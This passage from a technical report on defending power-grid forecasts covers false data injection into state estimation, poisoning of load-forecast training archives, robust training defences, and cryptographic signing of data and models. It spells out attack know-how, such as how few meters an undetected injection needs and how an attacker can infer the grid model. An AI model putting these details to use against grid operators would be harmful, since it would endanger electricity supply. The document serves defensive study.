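which is the old residual. The size of c does not matter. In the table's third row c is (10, 0), and in the last it is (10, −10). The last attack leaves the substation's total correct, so a regional demand forecast built on these records would be unharmed while the forecast for each feeder went wrong.

The attacker has to know H and control every meter that Hc changes. There are often few such meters, because each bus in a grid connects to only a few others. Liu, Ning and Reiter counted them for a model grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters in the 2011 journal version of their paper.

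| Attacker's aim | Meters needed |
|---|---|
| Any undetected error | 4 |
| A chosen error in one state variable, the rest unchanged | Typically about 10, always under 40 |
| Chosen errors in ten state variables, the rest unchanged | 55 to 140 |

These counts assume that the attacker can choose the meters. An attacker with access to a random set of meters would need 30% to 70% of them for a reasonable chance of success. Many of the meters are in guarded substations, and H changes whenever the operator takes a line out for maintenance. The researchers concluded in 2011 that such attacks "do not pose immediate threats to our power grids". They had tested only the DC model, which becomes less accurate on large grids, and they thought experienced staff might notice something odd.

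The need to know H has since become less of an obstacle to attackers. Anyone who watched the three meters for a week would see that the third reading is always the sum of the other two. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment* that an attacker can infer much of a large grid's H from past readings in a similar way. In simulations in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026), tampering without a model of the grid passed the residual test about 83% of the time.

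The harm comes from how the operator responds to the false readings. Giani, Bent and colleagues, in *Smart Grid Data Integrity Attacks and Grid Operations*, describe two areas joined by a line that can carry 200 MW. The first area uses 300 MW and generates 100 MW at an expensive plant. The second uses 200 MW and generates 400 MW at a cheap plant, so the line is at its limit. False readings then make 100 MW of the first area's demand appear to be in the second. (The paper gives the second area's false demand as 400 MW, but only 300 MW would balance the generation.) The operator shuts the expensive plant and orders 500 MW from the cheap one. The operator's screens still show 200 MW on the line, but it is carrying 300 MW. Protective equipment would normally disconnect the line before it overheated, so Giani and colleagues assume that the attacker has disabled that too.

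### Making the equations harder to satisfy

One defence is to secure some of the meters so well that nobody can falsify them. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that to detect these attacks it is necessary and sufficient to protect a set of "basic measurements", which has just enough meters to determine the whole state. In the substation, any two of the three meters are enough. If only the total is protected, an attacker can still shift 10 MW from one feeder's reading to the other's.

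By the same count, the 300-bus grid would need about 300 protected meters, more than a quarter of its meters. An operator that can't afford this has to choose which attacks to make difficult. *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* finds that choosing the best small set of meters to protect is a very hard computing problem on a large grid, and offers a fast approximate method.

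Phasor measurement units measure the voltage angle at a bus directly, whereas state estimation has to infer it from power flows. The angle is the position of the alternating voltage in its cycle relative to a reference point. Yang, Jiang and colleagues report in *PMU Placement in Electric Transmission Networks for Reliable State Estimation* that the units take 6 to 60 samples a second, but that replacing all the older meters with them would cost too much. Giani and colleagues calculate that p + 1 well-placed units can block p known attacks, assuming that the units' own data are sound.

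That assumption is now doubtful. The units send their data over wide-area networks, which *Attack-Resiliency Analytics for Wide-Area Control Systems in Smart Grids* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) treats as open to tampering. In its model of the controls that damp swings between regions, detectors trained on normal operation cut the simulated attacker's score by 15.5% to 55%, but an undetected attack remained possible in every case. The units also all take their time from GPS. On a 60 Hz grid, a clock error of one millisecond in one unit shifts its reported angle by 21.6 degrees.

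An operator can also change H faster than an attacker can learn it. Some lines carry devices that alter their reactance, which determines how power divides between parallel lines. Suppose two such lines share 90 MW equally, and an attacker plans to fake another 10 MW by adding 5 MW to each reading. If the operator has since changed the split to 60 and 30 MW, a real 10 MW increase would add 6.7 MW to the first line and 3.3 MW to the second. The false readings of 65 and 35 MW therefore leave a residual of about 2.2 MW instead of the zero the attacker expected, and the residual grows with the size of the false increase.

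Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, tested this defense on a 14-bus model grid. Their attacker knew the old settings and had also disguised the false data to evade a neural-network detector.

| Defence | Attacks caught | Extra generation cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ten neural networks that vote | 94.2% | None |
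| Large reactance changes and the residual test | Over 99% | 1.6% |
| Small reactance changes and ten voting networks | Over 99% | 0.1% |

Of the $72,000 an hour that the simulated Swiss grid cost to run, 1.6% would be about $28,000 a day and 0.1% about $1,700. The operator would have to change the settings every few hours, before an attacker could relearn them. But the method cannot protect the two feeders, because they have no parallel path and their readings need only add up, whatever the reactances are.

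Other researchers train detectors on the physics. In *Joint Sensor Deployment and Physics-Informed Graph Transformer for Smart Grid Attack Detection*, Elnour, Saleh and colleagues (2026) chose the sensor positions together with the detector and tested the method on seven model grids. The average F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, was 93%. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as 0.3% in one place and 2% in another. Giani and colleagues describe a Midwest operator whose estimator collects data every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. If the rate applies to each run, that operator would get about 9 false alarms a day at 0.3% and about 58 at 2%.

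### Second sources for a forecast

An operator cannot check a weather forecast with a residual test this strict, because no equation fixes tomorrow's temperature. The operator can compare it with another supplier's forecast for the same place and hour. ISO New England (2025), the grid operator for the north-eastern states, lists station forecasts from several vendors among its sources. MISO's meteorologists also monitor incoming forecasts, and according to PCI Energy Solutions (2025), a software company, MISO modifies forecasts that appear inaccurate.

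How the operator combines the suppliers' forecasts matters as much as the number of suppliers. If three suppliers forecast 86, 87 and 98 °F, the average is 90.3 °F and the median is 87 °F. An attacker inside one supplier can push the average as far as the gate allows, but the median will stay within the range of the two honest forecasts. Using the median loses some accuracy on ordinary days, because it ignores which supplier has done best lately.

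Readings from neighbouring stations can also provide a check, as they did at Charles de Gaulle. If a station normally reads within 1 °C of the value estimated from its neighbours, a 5 °C jump that none of them shares stands out. But a thunderstorm or sea breeze can also cool one station alone, so a mismatch is a reason to ask the station's owner about the reading rather than correct it automatically. Remote stations may have no useful neighbours.

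Satellite pictures of clouds give an estimate of the sunlight reaching a solar farm, which can be combined with the farm's size to estimate its output. If a 100 MW farm reports 20 MW when the estimate is 75 MW, its panels may have failed, the operator may have told it to cut output, or the reading may be false. The estimate is useful because it does not rely on data from the farm's own equipment. It is rough for a single farm and better for a region, where errors partly cancel.

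The operator can also run a simple model beside the complex one. EPRI's *Load Forecasting Initiative* describes the research institute's trial of nine commercial providers, which forecast solar output at four sites for three months. EPRI scored them against simple reference forecasts, and some providers beat these by wide margins. An operator could use the same kind of reference to trigger an alarm when the complex model suddenly departs from it.

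The Swiss neural networks reacted far more strongly to small temperature changes than a plain formula would, so comparing their forecasts with those of a simple model given the same false temperature would expose an attack that exploits this sensitivity. The comparison would not expose a false heatwave, because both models would forecast high demand. Catching that requires a simple model that uses a different weather supplier or no weather data. If the operator also wants to catch poisoning, the simple model needs training records from an older copy of the archive.

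### Sources with one origin

Different weather companies are not fully independent sources. POWER's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Develop Electricity Load Forecasts* explains that they rely on public and proprietary weather models, and that a main difference between them is how they blend the results. Two companies that both rely heavily on ECMWF will agree with each other even when ECMWF is wrong. Ownership can overlap too. ISO New England's *List of Weather-BTMPV-Wind Forecast Vendors* has separate entries for DNV and StormGeo, with the query "DNV Sub?" beside StormGeo.

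An operator can measure the overlap from past errors. If two suppliers each typically miss by σ degrees and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical gap between their forecasts is

σ × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

When σ is 3 °F, unrelated suppliers typically differ by 4.2 °F, and suppliers with a correlation of 0.8 by 1.9 °F. A false 4 °F change in one supplier's feed is therefore hard to detect by comparing the unrelated pair, but it is about twice the usual gap between the related pair. Related suppliers are better for detecting tampering with one company's feed, but useless for detecting tampering with a model or satellite that both rely on. Even for the related pair, an alarm set at twice the usual gap would go off falsely in about one comparison in 20. Buying from one supplier of each kind makes more sense than buying from two of either.

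Computer clocks raise the same problem, and the guidance for them is older. *Network Time Protocol BCP* (Reilly, 2019) advises on setting the clocks of machines on the internet and includes a section on using enough time sources. In an early draft, Reilly recommended several different types of reference clock and noted that three sources become two if one fails, and that even four ran into trouble at the leap second of June 2015. Honest sources disagreed then because some operators spread the extra second over a longer period and others did not. Honest weather suppliers could also disagree, if one reported the temperature on the hour and another the hourly average.

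### When two sources disagree

Two suppliers may forecast peaks of 86 °F and 90 °F, with no evidence to show which is right. Averaging them gives the operator 88 °F, a temperature that neither supplier expects. If an attacker has altered one of the forecasts, the average still includes half of that change.

Under the draft guidance on clocks, operators should find out why sources disagree and stop using a defective one. A forecaster can telephone both suppliers, look at yesterday's forecasts from each, or consult a third source with a different origin. The morning's temperature readings will also begin to match one forecast better than the other before the afternoon peak.

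If the operator must commit power stations before then, it can compare the costs of being wrong. Let S be the cost of planning for 86 °F when 90 is true, E the cost of planning for 90 °F when 86 is true, and p the probability that 90 is true. Planning for 90 °F is cheaper on average when

p > E / (E + S)

If a shortage costs ten times as much as surplus power stations, the operator should plan for the hotter day whenever its probability exceeds 1 in 11. This rule protects against an attacker who tries to cause a blackout by hiding a heatwave from one feed. It also helps a company that profits when the operator buys too much, since one inflated forecast is enough to trigger the purchase. The operator can limit that loss by keeping fast-starting stations ready instead of running slow ones all day. It can also log each disagreement to identify a supplier whose forecasts repeatedly cost money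 on days that turn out mild.

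## Training methods that limit the damage from bad data

Some false data will pass every check and comparison, so an operator may also want a training method that limits the harm from such data. Robust regression and trimming reduce the influence of false training records. Adversarial training and data repair deal with false live inputs. Training separate models on separate parts of the archive provably limits how far a given number of false records can move a forecast. Most of these methods slightly reduce accuracy on clean data, and most tests of them used attackers who did not know about the defence.

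### Robust regression

In the earlier example, an attacker raised 30% of the records for an 8,000 MW hour by 20%, and least squares put the forecast 480 MW too high. The median stayed at exactly 8,000 MW, but only because the true records were all identical. If true demand instead varies around 8,000 MW with a standard deviation of 2%, or 160 MW, the false records all lie above the true ones, and the median of the whole set is the value that 71% (50/70) of the true records fall below. This median is about 90 MW, or 1.1%, too high.

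Raising the same records by 50% would do no more harm, because the median depends on how many records lie above it, not how far above. On clean data, the median is slightly less accurate than the average, typically missing by about 7 MW instead of 6 MW with 730 records. Real models can lose more accuracy, as the 2022 version of support vector regression did on the competition data.

*A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* gives every record its own correction, zᵢ, and fits the model to the corrected records:

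minimise ½ Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ) − zᵢ)² + δ Σ |zᵢ / (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))|

The second sum is a penalty that discourages corrections. Dividing each correction by the record's error makes the penalty roughly a count of corrected records, so correcting a huge false value adds about as much to the penalty as correcting a moderate one. The method leaves a record alone if its error r is smaller than √δ, and otherwise shrinks the error to δ/r. In Song and Wang's simulations, δ is six times the variance of the noise, which puts the cutoff at about 390 MW in the example. The method would then move a record from 1,600 MW above the fitted value to 96 MW above it.

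The table shows how far above 8,000 MW each method would end up, assuming normally distributed noise.

| Change to 30% of the records | Least squares | Median | Outlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2% | 48 MW | 46 MW | 47 MW |
| +5% | 120 MW | 86 MW | about 100 MW |
| +20% | 480 MW | 90 MW | 3 MW |
| +50% | 1,200 MW | 90 MW | under 1 MW |

The outlier model almost eliminates the effect of large changes, but an attacker who knew the method would choose changes of about 5%, which lie close to the cutoff. Neither robust method helps against changes of 2%, because records changed by that little look like ordinary noise. The benefit is a cap on the damage, here a little over 1%.

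Song and Wang tested a two-stage version on ten series of New England load data. Without an attack, its average MAPE was about 4.1%, virtually the same as the standard regression benchmark. They report that it forecast much better than the benchmark under attack, but they show those results only in charts, and the paper is an unfinished draft with placeholder text for its conclusion. The attacks were random and not adapted to the defence. In their simulations, the method tolerated fewer false records as the number of input variables grew, and the load benchmark has 285. The simulations also assumed that the size of the ordinary noise was known, whereas an operator would have to estimate it from records that might already be false.

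### Trimming

A trimmed model ignores the records that fit worst. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, proposed a procedure called TRIM for linear regression:

1. Estimate how many records are clean, and pick that many at random.
2. Fit the model to them.
3. Calculate the model's error on every record in the archive, and keep the same number of records with the smallest errors.
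4. Fit the model again, and repeat until the total error stops changing.

In the 8,000 MW example, the operator would keep 70% of the records. The first random selection contains about 30% false records, so the first fit is near 8,480 MW. True records differ from that fit by about 480 MW and false ones by about 1,120 MW. The next selection therefore contains almost only true records, and the fit drops to about 8,000 MW.

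Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on predictions of drug doses, loan interest rates and house prices. They added false records, up to 20% of the number of clean ones, and chose both the inputs and the recorded value of each. On the house prices, this multiplied the mean squared error (the average squared gap between predicted and actual values) of one undefended model by 60. With TRIM, the error was within 1% of that of an unpoisoned model in every test. Huber regression, a robust method that squares small errors and counts larger ones in proportion to their size, did more than three times worse than no defence on the house prices. They explain that robust methods are designed to handle outliers, while their false records resembled real ones.

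They also proved a limit. If the false records amount to a share α of the clean ones, the best possible trimmed model satisfies

error on a subset of the clean records ≤ error of the unpoisoned model / (1 − α)

With α at 20%, the error can grow by at most a quarter. But TRIM may not find the best possible trimmed model, and the subset can leave out a share α of the clean records, which for a grid operator could include every heatwave.

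The tests also favoured the defender. Jagielski and colleagues gave TRIM the exact number of false records and designed the attack against the undefended model. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, gave TRIM wrong estimates. When 4% of the records were false, a low estimate left some of them in, while a high one removed useful true records. Both raised the error on separate test data. Their variant, iTrim, tries a series of estimates and measures the error on the records it keeps. This error falls steeply while false records remain, and iTrim stops where it levels off.

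They tested iTrim on 26 data sets against an attack that takes real records and moves the recorded value to the far end of its permitted range. The attacker needed only similar data and knew nothing about the model or the defence. In a test on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, 2% false records raised the typical model's error by 29%, and iTrim removed almost all of the increase. The bend is easy to find when false values are this extreme. If an attacker raised loads by only 2%, there would be no clear bend, and iTrim would probably keep most of the false records. Huber regression's error rose by only 1% in this test, probably because the attack left the inputs realistic.

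*With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020) introduced a stronger attack, which scatters the training data as widely as possible. Against undefended models, it typically caused errors 1.2 to 4 times as large as those from Jagielski and colleagues' attack, depending on the data set. TRIM still removed the false records. The paper's defence, Proda, fits models to many small random groups of records, enough that at least one group almost certainly contains no false records, and then builds on the best fit. If 20% of the records are false, Proda needs about 38 groups of 6 records, but more than 800,000 groups of 50. Each group needs more records than the model has input variables, so Proda is impractical for the 285-variable load benchmark.

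The paper also reports that overestimating the share of false records does no harm, which contradicts Müller and colleagues. The results probably differ because of how the paper measures error. Some of its defended models have errors far below those of models trained on clean data, and on bike-rental data the error falls to about 10⁻¹⁹, which no real forecast could reach. These figures appear to measure the fit to the records that the defence kept, and dropping difficult records always improves that fit. Müller and colleagues used separate test data, so their warning against overestimating is more reliable.

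That warning matters for load data because extreme days are rare and hard to fit. An operator who discards the worst-fitting 10% of a year's records may lose many of the hottest afternoons. Trimming separately within each temperature range would be safer, although an attacker could then concentrate false records in the hottest range, which has the fewest true ones. Trimming also works poorly against backdoors, because the model soon fits backdoor examples as well as the rest, so TimeGuard selects data by other tests.

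### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a model for false live inputs by showing it false inputs with the correct answers:

minimise over W: Σ max (f(x̃ᵢ; W) − yᵢ)², where each x̃ᵢ lies within ε of the true input xᵢ

For each training example, the program finds the permitted change that does the most harm. It then adjusts the parameters W to reduce the resulting errors, and repeats both steps. Searching for these changes makes training much slower.

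In an early study of load forecasting, *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2019) altered the inputs only once, before training began. They multiplied randomly chosen values by random factors within a set range and kept the true demand as the target. They report that the resulting network resisted attacks better than an ordinary one. However, the test attacks also multiplied inputs by a factor, so the network had been trained on much the same kind of attack. The study did not test an attacker who knew about the defence and calculated the most damaging change. The 2025 study of cloud photographs found that training on altered images largely restored the accuracy of solar forecasts.

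The toy formula *demand = a + b × temperature* shows the cost. Take the 2,600 MW per °F of PJM's hottest days, afternoon temperatures with a standard deviation of 5 °F, and training inputs with random errors of up to 4 °F either way. The random errors have a variance of 16/3, so least squares now finds a slope of

2,600 × 25 / (25 + 16/3) ≈ 2,140 MW per °F

A false change of 4 °F then moves the forecast by about 8,600 MW instead of 10,400 MW. But on a day that really is 10 °F hotter than average, the forecast is about 4,600 MW too low. This does more harm than good, because it weakens a real link between weather and demand. Neural networks can gain more, since some of their sensitivity seems to be a quirk of training, as in the Swiss experiment. An operator should therefore judge an adversarially trained model on the hottest and coldest days, when the loss of accuracy is likely to be greatest.

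### Repairing the inputs

Data repair tries to restore a forecasting model's inputs without changing the model. Zhou, Canady and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Power Grid Load Predictions*, simulated a local network with 109 customers, whose smart meters feed an LSTM that forecasts the next hour's total load. Their defence trains an autoencoder on the meters' normal readings. For each forecast, the defence hides a random part of the readings, reconstructs it from the rest, and replaces any reading that differs too much from its reconstruction, repeating these steps 20 to 80 times.

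A dynamic version runs three levels of sensitivity at once. After each hour it compares their forecasts with actual demand and gives more weight to the level that came closest. The attacker could change the readings of 10% to 50% of the meters by up to 20% each, and knew the forecasting model and the basic detector. The table gives the mean squared error when the defence hid 5% of the readings and ran 80 times. Without an attack or a defence, the error was 0.126.

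| Meters altered | No defence | Repair | Dynamic repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.173 | 0.141 | 0.149 |
| 20% | 0.311 | 0.143 | 0.149 |
| 30% | 0.538 | 0.232 | 0.188 |
| 40% | 0.921 | 0.523 | 0.301 |
| 50% | 1.329 | 0.862 | 0.500 |

Repair worked well until about a fifth of the meters had been altered. Its results depend heavily on its settings. With 40% of meters altered, the dynamic version had an error of 0.994, worse than no defence, when it hid 20% of the readings and ran 40 times. Zhou and colleagues attribute such failures to false alarms, which lead the method to replace good readings with rougher estimates. They do not report how repair affects forecasts when nobody is attacking, which is the normal state of a grid and the most important case to know about.

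The attacker's knowledge was also incomplete, since the attack checked its changes against the basic detector but apparently not against the repeated random repair. An attacker who planned for the randomness might do better. The dynamic version also needs the true demand for the previous hour. If that figure comes from the same meters, the attacker can influence which sensitivity level the system relies on.

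Moradzadeh, Mohammadpourfard and colleagues (2022), in *Electric load forecasting under False Data Injection Attacks using deep learning*, built an autoencoder into the forecasting network. Using data from the distribution grid of Tabriz, Iran, they report that it forecast load more accurately than other methods from an hour to a week ahead, both with ordinary noise and under a stealthy attack. The results are encouraging for accuracy on clean data, but a test against one attack does not show how the network would perform against an attacker who adapted to it.

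### Provable limits from separate partitions

All the methods so far leave room for a cleverer attack, and even TRIM's proof covers only an ideal version of the procedure. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) describes a defence whose guarantee holds against an attacker who knows everything about the defence. A fixed rule assigns each training record to exactly one group, and the operator trains one model on each group, so a false record can corrupt only one model. The operator then uses the median of the models' forecasts.

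Suppose 11 clean models would forecast, in order, 7,900, 7,930, 7,950, 7,970, 7,985, 8,000, 8,010, 8,030, 8,050, 8,070 and 8,100 MW. The median is 8,000 MW. If an attacker corrupts any two of the models, even to the point where they forecast zero or a million, the median stays between the fourth and eighth clean forecasts, 7,970 and 8,030 MW. In general, the number of false records that the forecast can withstand is

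R = (number of models at or below the limit) − (T + 1) / 2

where T is the number of models, an odd number, and the limit is the highest forecast the operator will accept. For 8,030 MW this gives 8 − 6 = 2, and for 8,100 MW it gives 11 − 6 = 5. The same calculation works for a lower limit. The count also depends on the assignment rule. If the rule uses only a record's date, an altered load stays in its group and counts once. If it also uses the load, the alteration removes a record from one group and adds one to another, so it can corrupt two models.

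Five records is far fewer than the 219 of 730 changed by the attack in the 8,000 MW example. A guarantee against 219 changes scattered across the groups would need at least 439 models, with fewer than two records each on average. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) notes that partition methods can require thousands of models and thousands of times more data than a single model. Its own method provides guarantees for a single training run and, in the simplest case, takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training.

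Hammoudeh and Lowd tested their methods on five regression data sets, including one that predicts ground temperature from date, time and location. They counted a forecast as protected only if it stayed within a set distance of the true value, 3 °C for temperature. On two small data sets, one of house prices and one of life expectancy, a refined version whose models shared some of their training data protected half of the forecasts against changes to 1% of the training records, but only if those changes were deletions. Splitting the data into the most groups reduced the share of forecasts within the limit by up to 28%, compared with one model trained on all the data, and a grid operator would have this loss of accuracy every day.

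Time series are harder to protect because one reading belongs to many training examples. A model that reads the past 24 hours to forecast the next one uses each hour's load once as the answer and 24 times as an input. If the operator assigned these 25 examples to 11 groups at random, one false reading would reach about ten of the groups and the guarantee would no longer hold. Calculating a shared average or scale from the whole archive would also spread the error to every model.

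The operator can avoid this by dividing the data into unbroken stretches of time instead, and discarding examples that cross a boundary. Splitting two years into 11 stretches gives each model about 66 days of data. An intruder who altered four months of loads, the most that PJM's rules let a utility revise, would affect at most three of the models. But a model trained only on spring data would have no heatwaves to learn from, so it would forecast July poorly, and the median of 11 such models would not be much better.

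Assigning whole weeks in rotation loses about a seventh of the examples but gives each model nine or ten weeks from different seasons. However, one altered month can overlap as many as six weeks and so corrupt six models, one more than the median can withstand. Four altered months would corrupt all 11. The arrangement that forecasts better therefore protects less against a long run of false corrections. Neither arrangement protects against a false live feed, since all 11 models would receive the same wrong temperature.

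## Signing data, recording its origin and undoing a contamination

Robust training limits the harm from false records without identifying them. To remove them, an operator has to know where each record came from and whether anyone has changed it since. Cryptography can establish both, but not whether the original reading was true.

### One meter file, from the substation to the model

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from the whole content of a file. A toy version multiplies each hourly reading by its position in the file, adds the results and keeps the remainder after division by 97. For substation readings of 404, 407, 411 and 418 MW this gives

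1 × 404 + 2 × 407 + 3 × 411 + 4 × 418 = 4,123, remainder 49

If someone changes the last reading to 397 MW, the remainder becomes 62. This toy hash function is easy to defeat, because raising the first reading by 2 MW and lowering the second by 1 MW leaves the sum unchanged. Cryptographers design real hash functions, such as SHA-256, so that nobody has a practical way to find two files with the same code.

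A hash alone does not stop an attacker, who can change the file, calculate the new hash and send both. A digital signature prevents this by tying the hash to a key. As CISA's *Post-Quantum Considerations for Operational Technology* (2024) explains, each participant has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it can give to anyone. The utility signs the file's hash with its private key, and the grid operator checks the signature with the utility's public key. A certificate from an organisation that both sides trust confirms that the public key belongs to the utility.

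| Step | Signed content | Signer | Where the check belongs | Tampering it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meter reports to the utility | Each reading and its time | Meter | Utility's receiving system | Changes on the connection |
| Utility submits the hourly file | Hash of the file | Utility | Operator's gate, before any program opens the file | Changes in transit, files from strangers |
| Operator stores the file | List of hashes of all stored files | Archive system | Training program, before each run | Later edits to the archive |
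| Training produces a model | Hashes of the training files, the program and the finished parameters | Training system | Forecasting computer, when it loads the model | A replaced model |

If an operator checks the utility's signature on incoming data and then discards the signature, an intruder can later edit the archived data without invalidating any signature. The archive's own signing key also has to be out of the intruder's reach, or they can sign the edited version.

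An attacker could also block today's weather forecast and resend the one from three days ago, whose signature is still valid. The supplier should therefore sign the issue time and a sequence number along with the data, and the operator should reject anything out of date or out of order.

### Signing systems in use

The main security standard for grid communications is IEC 62351, a series from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It protects the protocols that carry data within substations, between substations and control centres, and between control centres (Seewald, *IEC 62351*, 2025). Much of the series relies on certificates and digital signatures.

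Signatures are too slow for the fastest substation messages, which carry measurements of current and voltage. According to *A Lightweight and Post-Quantum Secure Framework for IEC 61869-9 Sampled Value Communication* (2026), the 2007 edition of the relevant part of the standard recommended signatures made with RSA, a widely used algorithm. Checking a signature took several milliseconds, but a new message arrives every 0.25 milliseconds.

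The 2020 edition uses message authentication codes instead. The sender calculates a code from the message and a secret key shared by a group of devices, and the receiver discards any message whose code does not match. This is much faster, but *Cyber Attacks Detection, Prevention, and Source Localization in Digital Substation Communication* (2025) points out that any device in the group can forge messages that appear to come from any other. A forecaster does not face this trade-off, because a program that loads files every hour has plenty of time to check signatures.

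It is unclear how many utilities use IEC 62351. *IEC 61850 What Are You Waiting For?* (Milschiltz, 2025) reports that nearly all European utilities but very few North American ones use IEC 61850, the main substation protocol that IEC 62351 protects. A utility can run IEC 61850 without that protection, so its use is weak evidence of security. The US laboratory PNNL held a workshop on concerns about adopting and using IEC 62351.

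Weather services exchange readings through the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency. In April 2025, the WMO began monitoring its new exchange system, WIS 2.0, in place of a procedure that had monitored the older system since 2017 (WMO, 2025). A weather service announces each new file with a short notification. Users can then download the file from a Global Cache instead of from the country that produced it. The notification format has an integrity field for a hash of the file, so users can check that the cached copy matches the announced one.

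The hash in each notification catches damaged downloads and files altered by a cache, but not tampering by someone who can rewrite both the file and the notification. A WMO draft of the notification format contains the sentence "No security considerations have been made for this standard" and describes core weather data as fully open. Data that anyone may read still need protection from alteration when forecasts depend on them. A signature from the originating weather service on each notification would provide that protection.

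Software companies have more experience with recording origins, because an intruder who alters a program during its build can reach every customer. The open format in-toto holds signed statements about how someone made a file, including the hashes of the result and its inputs. SLSA, a related framework, grades how far a customer can rely on such records. Its lowest build level requires only that a record exist. The next requires the build service to sign the record, and the highest also requires the service to isolate each build and keep the signing key away from the people who start builds. A training run fits the same scheme, with data files as the inputs and the model as the result.

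Many open-source projects sign their software with Sigstore, a free service that lets developers sign through an existing login instead of guarding a private key for years. A public log records each signature. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) hosts Sigstore and calls it the de facto approach to signing open-source code, with Kubernetes and Python among its users.

Signing the models themselves is newer. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced a tool that works with models of any format and size and accepts Sigstore signatures, certificates or ordinary key pairs. The tool calculates a hash for every file in the model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the whole manifest (Red Hat, *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*).

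A forecasting model needs this broad coverage. Many networks subtract the average temperature from each temperature input before using it, and that average may be stored in a small separate file. If someone changed it from 70 to 66 °F, the model would treat every day as 4 °F hotter, even though its parameters and the weather feed were unchanged.

Sigstore released *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) as alpha software. An operator could use it now for a model that it trains and runs itself, since the same organisation would then sign the model and check the signature.

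### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature does not protect against false data sent by the rightful signer, such as readings from a thermometer that someone has heated. If a utility employee raises the January loads by 5% and submits them under the utility's key, the file passes every check in the table above.

A signature gives the operator evidence of where a file came from, because an outsider could not have signed it without the utility's key. An investigation can therefore start with the people and systems that had access to the key. A code made with a shared key is weaker evidence, because any device that holds the key could have produced it.

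Signatures also can't verify data that someone has processed, because changing even one character changes the hash. Suppose a meter signs four quarter-hour readings of 400, 404, 408 and 412 MW, and a data company sends the operator the hourly average, 406 MW. None of the meter's signatures covers that number. The company can sign the average, but the operator then has to trust the company. PJM's calculated demand for a utility's area has the same problem, and a weather service's merged picture of the atmosphere is an extreme case.

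One remedy is for the company to keep the signed originals and list their hashes in a signed record. The operator can then request a random sample and repeat the calculation. If the company has falsified 5% of its hourly averages, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

For 60 averages, this is about 95%. A random sample would probably miss falsified data if a company changed only the ten hottest hours of the year, so the operator should always include the hours that matter most. Sampling is harder for household meters, whose detailed readings are private.

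*Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025), a report for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, examines which risks to AI data are already covered by existing security practices. Sherman divides the data into seven components: training data, testing data, models, their architectures, their weights, and the APIs and software kits that connect to them. He finds that access controls, continuous monitoring and encryption cover many of the risks, but that poisoned training data also needs filtering, and backdoors need tests of how the neural network behaves and how it is built. The report also recommends checking suppliers' own security.

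The finding on poisoning applies only partly to infrastructure forecasts. A chatbot's developer collects text that anyone can publish, but an attacker usually has to get into an archive or a supplier's system to change a load record. Access controls and monitoring make such changes much harder. Sherman's point still holds for people who already have permission to change records, such as the utility staff who correct past loads, and for customers who control their own meters. The operator needs the comparisons and robust training methods described in the earlier sections against both groups.

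### Keys, old equipment and weakened algorithms

Signing data requires ongoing work. If 5,000 devices have certificates that last two years, staff must renew about ten every working day. When a certificate expires, the operator's system rejects correct readings from that device, and staff may be tempted to switch the check off. A stolen key is worse, because every file signed with it since the theft becomes suspect and the date of the theft may be unknown.

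Many industrial devices cannot sign data. CISA found that industrial systems use signatures and public-key encryption far less than office computers do, partly because their technology is old. Some run software that works only on Windows XP. Others need extensive safety tests after every update, and older hardware may be too slow for added cryptography.

An add-on box can protect such a device without replacing it. *Quantum-Resistant Crypto-Agile Inline Authentication and Encryption Framework for IEC 61850 Digital Substations* (Gstür, Ramadan and Hagenmeyer, 2026) describes a system with a box between each device and the network. The boxes use signatures to identify one another and agree on a key, then protect each message with a faster shared-key method. In a laboratory test with substation equipment, protected messages arrived in under 3 milliseconds, the limit for this kind of traffic.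 The boxes can let incompatible traffic through, which makes installation easier but leaves that traffic unprotected. They also cannot detect false data from the device behind them.

The algorithms themselves can also fail. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. They will move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027 instead of several years from now.

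An operator cannot tell from the statement whether its signatures are affected. If they were, an attacker could sign a false weather forecast in the supplier's name, or sign altered firmware that makes a substation device report false values. The recommended remedy is to replace public-key algorithms, which digital signatures rely on, so operators have good reason to start by listing where they use these algorithms.

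Replacing a signature algorithm is slow because some devices have it built in. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) warned that the signatures a device uses to check its firmware may be difficult to update during its lifetime, and that buying the wrong equipment now could mean costly hardware replacement later. An opinion article in Eurasia Review, *The NSA's Quantum Warning Should Change What The World Buys* (2026), applies this warning to substations. Engineers may be able to replace a device's software, but have much less freedom to change the mechanism that decides which software it accepts. The article suggests writing tested and costed upgrades into purchase contracts.

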